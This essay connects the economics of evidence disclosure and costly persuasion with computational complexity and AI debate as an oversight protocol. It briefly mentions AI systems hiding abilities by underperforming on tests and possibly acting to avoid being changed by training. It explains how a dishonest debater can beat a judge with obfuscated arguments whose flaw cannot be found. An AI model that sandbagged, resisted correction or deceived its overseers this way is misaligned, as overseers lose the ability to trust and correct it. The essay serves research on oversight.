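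If the plaintiff may hide bad news, she does search. The arbitrator knows this and holds silence against her, so she has to search harder to avoid it. In equilibrium she spends £16,000 on an 80 per cent chance of learning the truth. She receives £96,000 if she proves her claim and £16,000 if she stays silent. Silence brings only £16,000 because 60 of every 100 cases end in silence, and the claim is true in just 10 of those. At this point, raising her chance of learning the truth by one percentage point costs her £400 and earns her £400 on average, because the claim is true half the time and proof is then worth £80,000 more than silence.

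Her average award is still £48,000, so the £16,000 is wasted to her. The plaintiff would gain by promising never to search, but she would want to break the promise if the arbitrator believed it. Lefebvre and Martimort (2026), in *A Demand-Side Driven Explanation of Niche Lobbying*, show that lobbyists face the same problem. They credit Henry (2009), among others, with the finding that people may pay for information mainly to avoid the unfavourable decision they would get with nothing to show.

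If the defendant can search on the same terms and both sides search equally hard, silence counts against neither of them, and the award stays at £48,000 when nobody shows anything. Proof is then worth only £48,000 more than silence to the plaintiff, so she buys a 48 per cent chance of finding the truth, and so does the defendant. The arbitrator is worse off, because she hears nothing in 52 disputes out of 100 and backs the wrong side in 26 of those, whereas she would back the wrong side in 10 out of 100 if only the plaintiff searched.

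Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, prove that this crowding out occurs generally when experts' payoffs rise or fall in proportion to the decision maker's belief. Each expert searches less if the others search more, whether their interests are opposed or aligned. A second expert can still help. If the search cost £32,000 × e² instead, the defendant's search would slightly reduce the average squared error of the arbitrator's awards. Xu and Suen also found that a sender has less reason to hide evidence when another sender can get independent information. But adding an opponent helps less than it would if everyone kept searching as hard as before.

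The library's advocates avoid this problem because they look for different things and the council sets their prizes to keep both searching. The plaintiff and the defendant investigate the same question, and nobody adjusts their rewards. In Lefebvre and Martimort's model, groups choose among several questions and end up specialising. A group that is alone on a question takes all the blame for silence about it, so it searches harder than it would if a rival shared the question. The groups would prefer to share a question and search less, but each gains by moving to a question of its own.

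### The price of a draw

Having to pay to search also changes what a sender wants to find out. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor cleared no guilty defendants, because precision cost him nothing. *Costly Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2014) adds a price on removing uncertainty, measured by entropy, which counts the toss of a fair coin as one bit. Suppose that removing one bit costs the prosecutor as much as a conviction is worth. Near-certainty is the most expensive thing to buy, so he chooses a rougher investigation, which produces 54 convictions per 100 defendants instead of 60. Three of the 46 people it clears are guilty.

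*Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (Jiang, 2024) derives the cost of an experiment from a sampling process in which the sender buys noisy observations one at a time until he has enough.

In all these models of paid information, the sender spends effort or money on a draw from a distribution that everyone knows. The library advocate spends £3,000 for a one-in-four chance of finding evidence. The engineer pays for a chance of a reading, and he and the board agree on how large its error is likely to be. Everyone can tell at once what a result means. Che and Kartik list "a mathematical proof" alongside witnesses and documents as things an adviser might find, as if a proof were another document that a longer search is more likely to turn up.

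An opponent can change how much a finding is worth. When the defendant starts to search, the value of proof to the plaintiff falls from £80,000 to £48,000. A 48 per cent chance of finding it still costs her £5,760, whatever the defendant argues. None of these models includes an opponent who can make the truth more expensive to find by choosing what to say.

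## Why computing an answer is not the same as buying information

The flood engineer and the library advocates paid for observations, which gave them information they could not have worked out from what they already knew. By contrast, anyone who knows the number 8,051 and the rules of arithmetic already has all the information needed to work out that 83 is a factor, but still has to do the computation.

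### What 8,051 already implies

Economists usually describe what a person knows by listing the states of the world that she thinks possible. When she learns something, she crosses states off the list. A certificate showing that a furnace's quality is 7 rules out the other nine qualities. The fact that 83 divides 8,051 doesn't rule out any states, because it is true in all of them. In this model everyone therefore knows it, along with every other theorem of arithmetic.

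Philosophers call this feature logical omniscience. A logically omniscient person knows everything that follows from what she knows. The problem goes back to the standard model of knowledge that Jaakko Hintikka set out in 1962. Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi surveyed the attempts to solve it in their 1995 textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge*.

In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, the prosecutor pays for the uncertainty he removes. A logically omniscient prosecutor has no uncertainty about arithmetic, so he would pay nothing for the factors of a 260-digit number.

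Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, describes a choice between $100 and a box. According to a blackboard, the box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and holds $200 otherwise. Suppose the digit is not 1. A standard economic agent takes the box, because the blackboard and the definition of a square root determine what is in it. A real person sees a gamble with perhaps a 90% chance of $200, and a cautious one might take the $100. Leonard Savage, who built the standard theory of decisions under uncertainty, acknowledged in 1967 that its postulates "imply that you should behave in accordance with the logical implications" of all you know. He suspected, but could not prove, that any attempt to improve the theory on this point would lead to a paradox.

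Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 is 1,591, but they cannot quickly name the prime factors of 1,591, although the two answers have the same content. Aaronson suggests asking which families of questions a person can answer in a reasonable time, instead of which single facts she knows. Someone can know a fast way to multiply without knowing a fast way to factor, and no rule of logic takes her from the first method to the second.

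### A verdict without a witness

Computing also separates knowing the answer from being able to prove it, though the economic models treat the two as one. Pierre de Fermat found that if p is an odd prime, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. An advocate can therefore test 8,051 by finding the remainder when 2^8050 is divided by 8,051. He starts from 2, squares repeatedly, doubles the result at certain steps, and keeps only the remainder each time, so he never has to write out 2^8050, which has more than 2,400 digits. Twelve squarings bring him to 2,274. That is not 1, so 8,051 is composite, though the test has not given him a factor. Someone who already has the factor 83 can confirm that the remainder is not 1 by dividing 2^8050 by 83 instead. This leaves 33, and it would have to leave 1 if 2^8050 left 1 when divided by 8,051.

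The advocate is now certain that the number is composite, but his squarings have not given him its factors, 83 and 97. For a 300-digit number, the test takes about a thousand squarings, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a practical way to factor a hard number of that length. The test can err only by making a composite number look prime. For example, 341 is 11 × 31, but it leaves a remainder of 1, as a prime would.

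What counts as a witness depends on what the judge can check. If she will do only one division, she cannot use the number 2,274, so the advocate knows the truth but cannot show it to her, whereas a judge willing to do a dozen squarings could run the test herself and would not need an advocate.

The economists' sender never gets into this position. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) traces the rules about evidence in games like Titova and Zhang's back to Grossman and Milgrom. Under these rules, if a number is composite, the sender can prove that it is, whatever he has managed to work out.

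*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defines knowledge in terms of computation. Roughly, a message gives its receiver knowledge only if she could not feasibly have computed its content herself. If a judge has a 300-digit number that is hard to factor, telling her its factors gives her knowledge in this sense, but no information in the economists' sense, because the factors follow from the number.

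### Theories that charge for thinking

A few economists and computer scientists have tried to model the work of reasoning. *Fact-Free Learning* (Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) begins with a conversation. Ann thinks that Russia might start a war against a Western country. Bob asks her for examples of wars between two democracies. She offers the war of 1812, soon runs out of cases, and decides that Russia may not be so dangerous. Bob has changed her mind without telling her any new facts, by pointing to a pattern in what she already knew. This cannot happen to a perfectly rational agent in the standard model.

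Aragones and colleagues use the formal example of an economist who has 100 variables that might explain growth and wants the 13 that explain it best. There are about 7 × 10^15 possible sets of 13, and a computer that ran ten million regressions a second would need more than 22 years to try them all. Checking a claim about how much a particular set explains takes only one regression. Aragones and colleagues prove that the general problem, deciding whether some set of a given size explains a given share of the variation, is NP-complete. It is therefore as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it.

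Checking a bought observation is rarely much easier than making it. If the town board doubts its engineer's flood reading, it can take another, but the second reading costs about as much as the first and has its own error. The board can check a claimed factor of a number conclusively with one division.

Even a sender who holds all the facts may have to compute which of them to show. Milgrom's furnace salesman could just pick his three best test results, because a good result is good whatever he shows alongside it. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, considers facts that change each other's meaning, as the facts in a lawyer's file often do. One fact may rule out several rival explanations but also make the client's own story a little less likely. The lawyer wants a selection that raises the jury's belief above some threshold. Wojtowicz's theorem is that deciding whether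 such a selection exists is NP-complete, though anyone can check a proposed selection quickly. His printed proof has a gap, because in the cases it constructs the lawyer does best by showing everything. The theorem is still true, because the lawyer's problem includes finding the fewest facts that together rule out every rival, which is a form of the NP-complete set cover problem.

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) includes the cost of computation in a game's payoffs. In one example, a player sees a long odd number and can either say whether it is prime, winning $2 if she is right and losing $1,000 if she is wrong, or decline to answer and take $1. In ordinary game theory she works out the answer, however long the number is. In Halpern and Pass's version she chooses a computer program instead of a move, and her payoff depends on what it costs to run that program on that number.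 She then computes the answer only if doing so costs less than the extra dollar. Guessing would also be a mistake. About one in 35 odd numbers of 31 digits is prime, so always answering "composite" would lose her nearly $27 a game on average.

Some standard theorems fail in these games. Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium if players are penalized more for choosing at random than for always making the same move. The revelation principle, which lets economists consider only arrangements in which each party reports everything it knows, also fails. Halpern and Pass describe a game in which a full report is too long. Two players hold long numbers that are either identical or different in nearly every digit, and they win by saying which, provided they send very little. They can do this by sending a mediator the first few digits, but sending the whole number exceeds the limit.

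In Halpern and Pass's model, running a program lowers a player's utility, but finding out how much each program lowers it, or which program is best, does not. They say that this suits players with enough experience to know these things already. An advocate facing a new question may have no such experience.

### What silence means when the sender has to compute

If the senders in the economic models had to compute what they show, their answers would be easier to check than to find, which would help the receiver. But the parties would not agree in advance on the odds of finding an answer, the difficulty would vary from case to case, and an opponent might be able to choose the case.

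Everyone in Dye's model knows p, the chance that the sender has evidence. If p is instead the chance that the sender has computed the answer, it is much harder to determine.

Suppose half of the numbers put before the judge are 300-digit primes and half are odd composites of the same length. The advocate for "composite" tries every prime below a million, which takes a computer a moment, and shows a factor if he finds one. If the composites were picked at random, he finds a factor for about 92 in 100 of them. Out of 100 numbers, he is silent about 50 primes and 4 composites, so when he is silent, the number is prime with a probability of about 93 per cent. If each composite is the product of two 150-digit primes, he never finds a factor. He is silent about all 100 numbers, so for the judge the probability stays at 50 per cent. The advocate did the same work in both cases, and the numbers look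 alike to the judge.

The judge could interpret the prover's silence correctly if she knew how the numbers were chosen. People know from experience roughly how often a given method succeeds on routine problems, but she can't tell from a single question which family of problems it belongs to. Aaronson's example is whether 432,150 is composite, which is hard for someone who sees only a large number and easy for someone who notices that it ends in 0. Someone who wants the judge to be wrong will pick products of two large primes. A dishonest debater may be able to do the same by choosing an argument whose flaw is hard to find.

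People who pay for evidence have the same problem. The library council offered each advocate £16,000 because a search had a one-in-four chance of success. Suppose that making the case for a bigger budget instead meant solving a problem, and that the real chance of solving it was one in a hundred. The prize would then be worth about £160 on average to the advocate, while the effort would cost her £3,000. She would not search, and the council might conclude from the missing evidence that there was no case.

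### When competition still reveals the truth

In the dispute over the fire, the judge reached the right figure because whichever party was harmed by her mistake could correct it. When the parties have to compute the answer, the harmed party must be able to work out the correction in the case at hand before time runs out. The owner and the insurer could do that because they only had to add up invoices. An advocate with ten minutes can stop a judge from ruling that 8,051 is prime. But if the number is a product of two 150-digit primes, he may know from the Fermat test that she is about to make a mistake and be unable to prevent it.

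The better-supported side can sometimes win a debate without refuting anything. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine two economists arguing about whether rises in the minimum wage go with higher or lower productivity. Thirty-two historical examples support one of them and eight support the other. A politician has time to verify only four examples from each, which both can easily produce. She can still find out who has more examples by adding an arbitrary requirement. If she says she prefers examples from countries with seven letters in their names, the economist with more examples is more likely to have them.

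One of Heckett and Conitzer's methods is to put all possible submissions in a random order, announce the order, and rule for the debater who submits the higher-ranked item. In this example, each item is a set of four cases. The better-supported economist can form 35,960 such sets and the other can form 70, so the wrong economist wins about twice in a thousand debates.

The calculation assumes that both economists find their best set. Suppose the politician announces the order as a formula that gives each set a random-looking score. Each economist then has to score his own sets to find the best, and the one who is right has more than 500 times as many to score. If each has time to score only 70, they are equally likely to win. Suppose instead that she prints the order as a list, with the best set at the top. Each economist reads down until he reaches a set he can submit. The one who is right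 has to read about 1,800 entries on average and the other about 900,000, so a shortage of time now helps the one who is right. The evidence and the ranking are the same in both versions, so when time is short, whether competition works depends on the computing each version requires.

Competition can also save a judge a great deal of work. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, 2025) studies a learner who wants the better of two black-box models and can consult two competing provers, only one of whom is honest. She can choose a model almost as accurate as the better one by checking the true answer at just one point, whereas with a single prover she would have to check it almost everywhere. The paper also proves lower bounds on how much work the provers must do, so the honest one needs enough resources to do his share.

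### Writing a computing cost as an information cost

An economist could reply that the old models can handle this. Before he calculates, the advocate is unsure whether 8,051 is composite, so the economist can assign him a probability that it is, treat the calculation as an experiment, and include a cost for running it. Aragones and colleagues regard this approach as compatible with their own and cite economists who have used it to model computation. Halpern and Pass use a similar device for a player who cannot tell whether a number is prime. They add two states of nature, one in which it is prime and one in which it is composite, although only one of them is possible.

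This works well for a routine calculation. If everyone knows that a job takes a week of computer time and costs £5,000, an advocate can treat the £5,000 as the fee for the answer.

Hintikka called states like the one in which 8,051 is prime "impossible possible worlds". Such states cause problems when economists use them more widely. By Lipman's count, allowing for any digit in each of the first 10,000 places of √2 takes at least 100,000 states, though only one is possible. Modeling someone who has not noticed that 200 × 1 is 200 requires a state in which the product is something else. It is also unclear how anyone should reason inside such a state. Lipman asks what a person would sensibly choose after learning that envelope A holds $10 more than B, B holds $10 more than C, and C holds $10 more than A.

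His own solution starts from the choices a person actually makes and adds only the impossible states needed to explain them. If she takes the $100, she must think it possible that the box is empty. This describes her ignorance well, but not how much work it would take her to end it.

Charging by the amount of uncertainty removed also gives the wrong prices. Someone could ask whether a 300-digit number is composite, or whether it has a factor other than 1 below a given limit. Either answer removes at most one bit of uncertainty. The Fermat test usually answers the first question quickly. A quick method for answering the second could be used to factor the number, because about 500 such questions would find the smallest factor by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie.

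The economist can instead set a separate price for each question. But then someone has to compute those prices, and the information model does not help with that. The prices would also have to change whenever an opponent made a different claim.

Complexity theory does not measure the work needed to answer a single question either. It describes how the work grows as questions get longer. Aaronson points out that perfect play on an ordinary chessboard might take around 10^60 steps, which no computer could carry out, but complexity theory counts the problem as easy because that number is fixed. He thinks complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience, and that it gives a good answer only in the limiting case where questions grow without bound.

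### The observation that debate leaves out

The debate models also leave out the case where one debater has seen something that his opponent has not. Both debaters and the judge start from the same input, and both debaters may consult the same human-judgement oracle, so anything one debater can work out, the other could too, given enough computing power. But a man selling his car may know that he crashed it in March. If nothing in the advertisement implies the crash, an opponent with unlimited computing power could not discover it by studying the advertisement.

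Giving one debater a witness does not fill this gap. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow it, but their prover announces the witness at the start, so the opponent and the judge have it too. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers a version in which only the prover receives the witness, and shows that an impossibility result about keeping it hidden carries over to debate. The witness would have to stay hidden from the opponent and the judge even if they cooperated. In either version, a witness only saves its holder a computation. An opponent with enough computing power could find one, but he could never learn about the crash by computing.

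The debaters studied by Lechner and colleagues lack knowledge of how the judge rules. In each round, both receive the same question and see the same verdict, and they try to learn from the verdicts which answers are right. In some cases, debaters who compete never learn this, while debaters who cooperate learn it after a fixed number of mistakes.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) presents an economic model of AI oversight in which the AI agent learns about the state from a private signal and never has to work anything out. The agent's abilities work like hard evidence, because it can hide an ability by doing badly on a test but cannot fake one it lacks. In one example, a designer tests an agent of unknown ability and bias before deciding which actions to permit. If more capable agents are less biased, she does as well as if she had known both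 from the start. If more capable agents are more biased, testing does not help, and the best she can do is offer every agent the same set of actions.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which helped fund that work, has also asked researchers to apply the economics of information to debate. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of UK AISI's research agenda, asks how AI systems whose objectives may differ from ours would choose what to reveal, how this interacts with debate, and under what assumptions debate protocols fail. It refers researchers to Milgrom's work on disclosure and Kamenica and Gentzkow's on persuasion. It also notes that, unlike in most economic models, training can change an AI sender's objective in response to what it has done, and a system aware of this may act to avoid being changed.

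UK AISI discusses bounded rationality under a separate heading. It notes that much alignment research models limited reasoning as limited computation, and asks whether modelling it differently would change the equilibria of the debate game. A debater who has seen something his opponent has not, and who must also work out what it implies, would fall under both headings.

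## Debaters with unlimited computing power, and false arguments whose flaw cannot be found

The first theory of AI debate assumed that each debater can work out everything that follows from the question. Irving and colleagues gave the debaters "arbitrary computational power", so only the judge's feedback limited them.

A debater with unlimited computing power is complexity theory's version of the informed sender. Grossman's seller knows how many apples are in the box because he packed it, and the debater knows whether 8,051 is prime because he can do any amount of computation. Neither has to decide whether investigating is worth the effort, so a judge can treat silence from either as an admission. The theory can then focus on how hard a question the judge can settle by listening to debaters who know the answer.

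### From one statement to many

The judge in this model is a polynomial-time procedure, so on her own she can answer only questions that are feasible for her to compute. If one debater may make one statement, she can settle the questions in NP, such as whether 8,051 is composite, because he can show her the factor 83. If an opponent may reply, she can settle more questions. Suppose Alice claims that Alaska is the best place for a holiday. No short evidence proves this, but if a better place exists, Bob will name it, and if he can't, the judge can believe Alice.

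If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

The mathematics behind the proposal predates it. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer showed in 1981 that the problems in PSPACE are exactly those a polynomial-time machine can decide if it may alternate between looking for one good move and considering every reply. In 1997 Feige and Kilian studied games between two players of unlimited power in front of a polynomial-time referee, and found that a few rounds are enough to decide any problem in PSPACE if the referee can question each player in private.

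Go also shows why a debate can be short. A novice who sees one move by a champion program cannot tell whether it is good. But if a second copy of the program replies and the two play to the end, the novice only has to count the score. Whether the first move was good depends on the whole tree of possible games, and she has seen only one branch. That branch is good evidence about the tree only if both players chose the best move at every turn.

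### The halving game

Irving and colleagues give a debate that settles how many primes lie below some limit. Suppose the limit is 1,024. The right answer is 172, and Alice says 173. She must split the range in the middle and state a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to her total. Bob then names the half whose count is false, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. One such debate might go like this:

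| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,023 | 173 | 172 |
| 512 to 1,023 | 76 | 75 |
| 768 to 1,023 | 38 | 37 |
| 896 to 1,023 | 19 | 18 |
| 899 only, after ten halvings | 1 | 0 |

Alice cannot get rid of the extra prime, because whenever she gives the true count for one half, her count for the other half is one too high. At the end she has to claim that 899 is prime, and the judge finds that it is 29 × 31. The judge has done ten additions and tested one number. If the limit were 2^300, the range would contain more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe, but the debate would take only 300 rounds.

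The same game checks any long computation that has no random steps. Alice states what the computer's memory contains at the end and at the halfway point, and Bob says which half of the run contains a mistake. They repeat this on the half Bob chose until only a single step is in dispute, which the judge checks. A run of a trillion steps takes 40 rounds. This also explains why debate reaches all of PSPACE. A memory of m bits has 2^m possible states, so a computation that uses only that memory either stops within 2^m steps or repeats forever, and m halvings are enough to search it.

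The game fails for a computation that includes chance, such as a simulation of the weather. Alice could choose the random events so that each step is plausible but the outcome is extremely unlikely, and Bob would have no false step to point to. Irving and colleagues left that problem open.

Bob has to know which half is false in each round, which can take a lot of computation. With a limit of 1,024, he can count the primes himself. With a limit of 2^300, his first choice requires checking Alice's count of the primes among about 2^299 numbers, and the best method Irving and colleagues knew of would take around 2^150 steps. An honest Alice would have the same difficulty, because she must state a correct count at every midpoint.

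Suppose Bob is sure that Alice's total is wrong but can't tell where. He can guess, but one wrong guess leaves him disputing a true count, which Alice can defend at every later step. In the game with ten halvings, his chance of guessing right every time is 1 in 1,024, the same as his chance of picking 899 at random from 1,024 numbers.

Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and do not expect anyone to train a system that can solve all of PSPACE. They also warn that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, "she may be able to lie in ways that Bob cannot refute", and they propose to make the debaters equally strong by having two copies of the same network debate each other. But two equally strong debaters may both be unable to find the flaw in a false argument.

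### Thirty-three bits for a billion gates

In a halving game the judge follows every round, but she could read much less and still judge correctly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, across the question and the debaters' statements, to be sure of the right verdict.

Some questions can be answered by a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her record or names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's name, the output Alice gave for it and its two inputs, and checks whether the output follows from the inputs. If the circuit has s gates, a gate's name takes about log₂ s bits,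 so the judge reads at most about log₂ s + 3 bits. For a billion gates, that is 33 bits.

The result extends to PSPACE. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out every step of the calculation the judge would use to reach a verdict, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of bits she reads then grows only as the logarithm of the length of the question. This is close to the minimum. If she reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the ones before, there are at most 2^ℓ positions she could ever look at, so she needs to read at least log₂ n bits to reach a verdict that depends on all n bits of a question.

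This is very good news for the judge's time, but it matters much less for the debaters, who have unlimited computing power in the model. The billion-gate case does not really need such power, since Alice has to evaluate a billion gates and Bob has to check them, which takes a laptop about a second. For the hardest questions in PSPACE, the debaters do need it, because they must first play the underlying debate perfectly, and having the judge read less of that debate does not reduce the computation this takes.

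### Debates between people

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people, with a human judge. One debater argued for the right answer to a question and the other for a wrong one. Many of the questions were physics problems, including ones about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string.

Dishonest debaters started with familiar tricks, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters avoided giving precise answers, so the new rules made both sides state their claims in each round, object to each other's claims, and continue with one disputed claim. Others made an ambiguous statement and decided later what it had meant. To prevent this, the rules for AI debaters require saving a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can ask that copy what the statement means, and the copy doesn't know which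 answer would now help the debater.

The scoring had to change because it rewarded overconfidence. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim a 98 per cent chance of being true and the liar gives it 99.99 per cent. If the win goes to whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the liar wins 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a scoring rule that heavily penalises near-certainty that turns out to be wrong, so the honest figure does better on average.

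They had no such fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with only a few false steps. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are false.

Suppose an inventor says that his wheel, which has weights sliding along its spokes, speeds up by itself. A physicist knows that it can't, because energy is conserved. The inventor says that the weights add at least five units of energy in the first half of each turn and take away at most four in the second. One of these claims must be false, but neither the physicist nor the inventor has calculated how the weights behave in either half. When she attacks either half, he splits it into two quarters and makes up figures for those. After ten rounds, the argument covers 1,024 short stretches of the turn, and perhaps only one has a false figure. She could work through the whole turn, but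 the inventor can make the wheel too complicated for that.

Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for such arguments. The liar picks a smaller claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say. He argues that the smaller claim is true and that his answer follows from it. Since his answer is false, at least one of these steps must be false, but he doesn't know which, so he can't reveal it. He then does the same with whichever step his opponent attacks. If the step he is defending is true, he is safe, and if it is false, he collects false assumptions, which he can use to support almost anything.

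The physicist's best reply is that each step has a small chance of being wrong. If the judge checks 20 of the 1,024 steps at random, she finds the false one about 2 per cent of the time. Otherwise she sees 20 correct steps, as she would if the argument were sound.

The judge could require whoever alleges a flaw to show it, but then a debater can win with a false argument whose flaw cannot be found. She could instead distrust any long argument that one side says is flawed, but then a liar can defeat a sound argument by saying it has a mistake somewhere. Honest arguments in the experiments were long too. Barnes and Christiano show two with less than half of the steps written out, and each already has around 30. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

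The physicist's trouble comes partly from how she knows the answer. She has used conservation of energy all her working life, so she can dismiss the wheel in a second. The judge has no such experience, so the physicist has to either justify the principle from simpler ones or follow the weights around the turn, where she can't use the principle to find which figure is false. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justifiably confident of far more than they could prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time. They expect the same of AI systems that have learned useful concepts from data.

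Barnes and Christiano say that, as far as they can tell, a liar could build a false argument whose flaw cannot be found for every physics question they studied. They give examples of these arguments but do not report how often liars won with them. They found the advantage of using them less clear in debates without a fixed structure, because a liar has easier tricks available. Irving and others had already pointed out that good play might be too hard to compute. The experiments added the finding that ordinary people can deliberately make good play too hard to compute, by a method that doesn't depend on the subject.

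### What limited debaters can prove

Barnes and Christiano extended the 2018 result with their rule about questioning saved copies. When the debaters have unlimited computing power, the rule expands what the judge can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes questions whose only known proofs are exponentially long. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust only claims in the class MA if the debaters are limited to polynomial time.

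MA stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who is powerful but untrustworthy, sends a single message. Arthur checks it in polynomial time and may toss coins. A type of claim is in MA if, when such a claim is true, some message makes Arthur accept with probability at least two thirds, and when it is false, no message makes him accept with probability above one third. MA is therefore roughly NP with a judge who can use randomness. Complexity theorists believe that MA is far smaller than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it.

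The drop happens because a judge cannot rely on limited debaters to find a flaw in an argument too large for them to search. She can trust the argument only if they can search all of it, or if its conclusion would hold even if a few steps were false. But a debater who can search the whole argument could write it out and have a computer check every step, as Arthur checks Merlin's message. In practice the checker would be a model trained to imitate a human judge. Debate would still save human time, but the judge could no longer use it to check arguments far longer than anyone could write.

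Later protocols try to address some of these problems. In doubly-efficient debate, introduced by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the honest side needs only polynomial time. In prover–estimator debate, the honest critic gives probabilities instead of locating the flaw.

### A number that must have a factor

Barnes and Christiano also illustrate the problem with arithmetic, where the judge's taste and patience do not matter. Suppose the dishonest debater says that 8,051 is prime. The honest debater knows from the Fermat test that it is composite. A composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which here is a little under 90. So the dishonest debater makes two claims:

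1. No prime from 2 to 60 divides 8,051.
2. No prime from 61 to 89 divides 8,051.

The honest debater knows that one of them is false, but the Fermat test doesn't tell him which. With such a small number he can try the divisions and find 83. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The dishonest debater picks some X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. If the honest debater could always tell which claim was false, and so reliably win the debate, he could factor RSA-2048 by halving the range about 1,024 times.

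Their wording should be corrected so that the claim about numbers above X stops at the square root, as it does for 8,051. RSA-2048 is the product of two primes, one on each side of its square root. If X is below the square root and the second claim covers everything above X, the larger prime makes that claim false, and the honest debater can attack it without factoring anything. With the range cut off at the square root, exactly one claim is false, and he cannot tell which without factoring the number.

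The dishonest debater can also complain that the honest argument contains a mistake that the debater cannot locate. The honest debater relies on a test for composite numbers and a proof that the test is correct, which consists of a lemma and a step from the lemma to the test. The dishonest debater can claim that one of these two parts is wrong but say it doesn't know which. Both sides then make the same complaint, but every step of the honest argument is correct, while the dishonest argument has one false step among about 10^308 numbers.

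Barnes and Christiano do not believe this example would defeat a real debate, because the two arguments look very different. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that a mistake in a proof about a primality test would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. The dishonest debater's failure to find a mistake would then count as evidence that there is none, just as an informed seller's silence counts against him. The judge could also refuse to accept arguments with the same structure as the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano worry more about arguments that look ordinary, and note that mathematicians have sometimes believed false proofs for years.

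Computers have since become much better at checking proofs, which helps the honest debater in arithmetic. *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^{o(1)}* (Rousseau, 2026) gives a proof of about 35,000 lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A reader has to understand only the 13 lines that state the result. A debater with such a proof doesn't need to persuade anyone that it has no hidden flaw. To give such a proof about the iceberg or the contract clause, someone must first turn the question into a formal statement, and people may disagree about whether the statement captures what they meant.

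### How safe is the assumption that factoring is hard?

The RSA-2048 example depends on the assumption that factoring is hard, and a proof that P differs from NP would not be enough to establish that. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, and whether it equals NP was still an open problem when Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* discussed it in November 2026. Factoring is an unusual problem in NP because the full list of a number's prime factors lets us quickly check whether the number has a factor below some limit, whether the answer is yes or no. Theorists doubt that the hardest problems in NP have this property. Recht (2026), in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, treats the security of encryption based on factoring as a separate question from P versus NP.

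People believe such problems are hard largely because many able people have failed to solve them quickly. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch remarks that this is worth noting but is not mathematical evidence. For the hardest problems in NP, he is more convinced by the fact that a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in NP. This reason doesn't apply to factoring, because as far as anyone knows, a fast way to factor would leave most of NP as hard as before.

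In October 2026 AI refuted one of these widely held assumptions, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" or "false" for n variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three variables. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed c above zero, every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps. OpenAI published an algorithm that beats this bound for every c, with a Lean proof, and Anthropic followed with its own.

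Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the exponent in the new algorithm grows like n × log log n / √log n. Ignoring constant factors and using base-2 logarithms, that is about 0.97n for a million variables and still about 0.67n for 10^30 variables. The method gives nothing new for many other problems in NP, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Theorists had derived many other hardness results from the hypothesis. Those results may still be true, but the hypothesis no longer supports them.

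Rousseau then used the same counting technique to get a theoretical result on factoring, in a paper he wrote less than 24 hours after the refutations appeared. He proves that a method using no random choices can find the smallest prime factor of an n-bit number in at most C × 2^(n/k) steps for every k, where C depends on k. The best earlier bound of this kind was about 2^(n/5). The new bound is lower for long enough numbers, but it is not polynomial.

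On 25 November Google Research posted two more papers on factoring, written by its AI system Cogentic. According to 杨's *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (2026), one proves a bound of the same form as the usual estimate for the number field sieve, the fastest method in practice, whose speed nobody had proved. The proved bound has a constant of 105 in the exponent, where the sieve's estimate has about 1.92. For RSA-2048, the estimate gives roughly 10^35 steps and the proved bound roughly 10^1,900, far more than trial division needs. In practice, progress has come from more computing. An Anthropic engineer used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number, and Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026) attributes the success to coordinating computers, not to a new algorithm.

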